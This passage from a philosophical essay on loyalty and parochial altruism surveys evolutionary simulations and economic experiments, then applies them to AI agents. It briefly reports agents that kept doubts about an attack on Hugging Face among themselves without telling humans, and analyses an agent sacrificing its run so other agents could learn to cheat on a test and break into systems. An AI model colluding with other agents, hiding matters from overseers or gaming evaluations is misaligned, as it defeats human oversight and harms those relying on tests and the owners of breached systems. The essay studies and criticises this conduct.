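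Another critic, R. E. Ewin, objects that loyalty requires people to set aside their good judgment. Kleinig replies that a loyal opposition can criticize the group while remaining committed to it. So loyal people can think for themselves, but this may not help outsiders much. In July 2026, some agents raised their doubts about the attack on Hugging Face only with other agents, and no human learned of the attack from them.

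The dispute matters less than it seems for judging a particular act. Keller points out that both sides judge an act of loyalty by its circumstances, especially by whether it serves other values. Neither side has to approve of a sacrifice just because it was loyal.

### How altruism and hostility could evolve together

Some researchers suspect that devotion to one's own group and hostility to outsiders have a common origin because they so often occur together. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) trace this idea to Darwin in *Parochial Altruism*. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated 20 groups of 26 people and showed how the two traits could evolve together.

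Each simulated person is either altruistic or not, and either *parochial* (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. In each generation, an altruist gives up 0.01 of its payoff to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group, and parochial people gain nothing. People with higher payoffs have more children, so within a group both altruism and parochialism tend to die out.

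War can reverse this. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight, because tolerant people have no quarrel with outsiders and the rest won't risk their lives for the group. Suppose such fighters make up 80% of one group and 50% of another, and everyone else is tolerant. The chance that a meeting between the groups turns hostile is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. The chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between their shares of fighters, here 30%. According to *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, an outline of the program, the stronger group wins such a war 65% of the time, and otherwise they draw. Either way, about 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the weaker group loses, 2.5 × 30% = 75% of its survivors die too, and the winners' children take their place.

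Neither trait can spread like this alone, because altruists have no wars to win without parochial people, and only altruists are willing to fight. It also matters that evenly matched groups avoid war, because fighters then mostly face groups with fewer fighters, so when they win, most of those who benefit are fighters like themselves. A fighter would still leave more descendants on average by staying out of the war, which makes fighting altruistic in the evolutionary sense.

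The simulated population was usually either peaceful or warlike. In peaceful periods, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In warlike periods, the figures were about two-thirds and three-quarters. Choi and Bowles say they have shown only how the two traits could have evolved together, not that genes for them exist. They add that teaching can redirect or override people's parochialism.

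### Parochial altruism in people

A year earlier, the economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr had published an experiment with members of two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea that were not hostile to each other. In the game, as *Beware of the Others?* (2006) describes it, one player received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and decided how much to give to a second player. A third player had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them to punish the first. Each kina spent reduced the first player's money by 3 kina.

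The less the first player gave, the more the third player spent on punishment. Third players spent much more if the victim belonged to their own group, and the most if the stingy player was an outsider. First players expected this, and were less likely to share equally when the third player came from their own group. The amount people paid to punish unfairness towards someone else therefore depended on the victim's group, even though such punishment seems public-spirited. Still, people did some sharing and punishing in every combination of groups, so their concern for fairness was weaker across groups but did not disappear.

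Later research only partly supports Choi and Bowles's model. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider its genetic version implausible. The researchers therefore tested whether conflict changes people's attitudes within their lifetimes. They measured altruism by having people divide money between themselves and a member of their group, and parochialism by having them divide it between a member of their group and an outsider.

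Among 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, both measures helped predict who would pay to benefit their own side at the other's expense. The predictions about conflict were less accurate. In Ethiopia, Nyangatom people who lived near a violent border were more altruistic than those further inland, but no more parochial. Americans were slightly more parochial towards groups they saw as in sharper conflict with their own, but no more altruistic.

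In the German and American samples, altruistic people also tended to be less parochial. The most common combination, found in 43% of all measurements, was concern for members of one's own group and even-handed treatment of outsiders. People can therefore be devoted to their group without disregarding everyone else, so we can't excuse that disregard as a necessary part of devotion.

### Whether reasoning widens the circle

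The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that even if evolution first limited people's concern to their relatives and their group, reasoning tends to extend it. Someone in a dispute with his neighbors won't persuade them by saying that an outcome is better for him. He has to give a reason they could accept too, which means treating his own interests as no more important than theirs. He can then apply the same reasoning to his group, since "this is better for us" is no more convincing to outsiders than "this is better for me" was to the neighbors. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they meant to go.

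Nothing forces people to extend impartial reasoning to outsiders. People need their neighbors' agreement because they have to live with them, but a powerful group may never have to justify itself to outsiders. The philosopher Andrew Oldenquist, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that "all morality is tribal morality". In his view, people reason impartially only within communities already defined by their loyalties. Someone who accepts this can treat his neighbors as equals and favor them over strangers without contradicting himself.

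Foot argued in 1972 that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Singer could ask such a man why the group boundary should matter, but he couldn't make him care about the answer. This limits how far Singer's argument can change people's behavior, but it doesn't show that Singer is wrong about what outsiders are owed.

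### An agent that helps others cheat

An agent that ends its run so that other agents can learn how to cheat on a test harms the people who rely on the test to find out what the models can do, and anyone whose systems the agents break into along the way. This is true even if the agent expected to pass and wanted the others to succeed for their own sake, which the evidence from July 2026 doesn't establish.

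Böhm and colleagues describe a person's preferences with a formula that can be applied to this agent:

x + αxᵢ + γxₒ

Here x is what the agent itself gains or loses, xᵢ is the result for its group, xₒ is the result for outsiders, and α and γ are the weights it gives to those two results. Suppose that through the sacrifice the agent loses 1 point, its group gains 5 and outsiders lose 10. If α is 0.6, the sacrifice is worth −1 + 0.6 × 5 − 10γ = 2 − 10γ to the agent, so the agent makes it whenever γ is below 0.2. The agent can do this without being hostile to outsiders, which would require a negative γ. If it gave outsiders the same weight as its own group, the sacrifice would be worth −4 and it would refuse. The agent's altruism toward its group comes from α, and the moral problem is its low γ.

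A behaviorist can agree that the act is altruistic, because the agent gave up its own prospects to improve those of others. The fault lies in how the agent behaves across different situations. Good people will do a lot for their friends, but they usually stop when it would harm a stranger. The behaviorist would therefore compare what the agent does when its sacrifice harms nobody else with what it does when outsiders get hurt. If it acts the same way in both cases, it behaves like the loyal gang member.

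For a functionalist, the agent has much of what moral concern requires, since it has an internal state that tracks how the other agents in its group are faring and outweighs its own loss. The fault is that this state leaves out outsiders. The agent may not register that anyone outside the group is affected, in which case better information might be enough to change its behavior. Or it may know about the harm and give it almost no weight, which is worse. Researchers could find out which by telling the agent plainly who would be hurt and seeing whether it still went ahead.

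Being a psychological altruist isn't enough to give this agent's act moral worth under the motivational criterion. On Arpaly's account, only right acts can have moral worth, and helping others cheat at strangers' expense isn't right, however kind the motive. The agent's fault is that it cares too little about everyone else to hold back, not that it cares about its comrades. A Kantian would add that the agent, like the helpful passer-by at the back door of the museum, never asked whether what its sympathy led it to do was permissible. We might still think better of it than of an agent that helped others cheat in return for a favor, just as we think better of a gang member who goes to prison to protect a friend than of one who keeps quiet for money.
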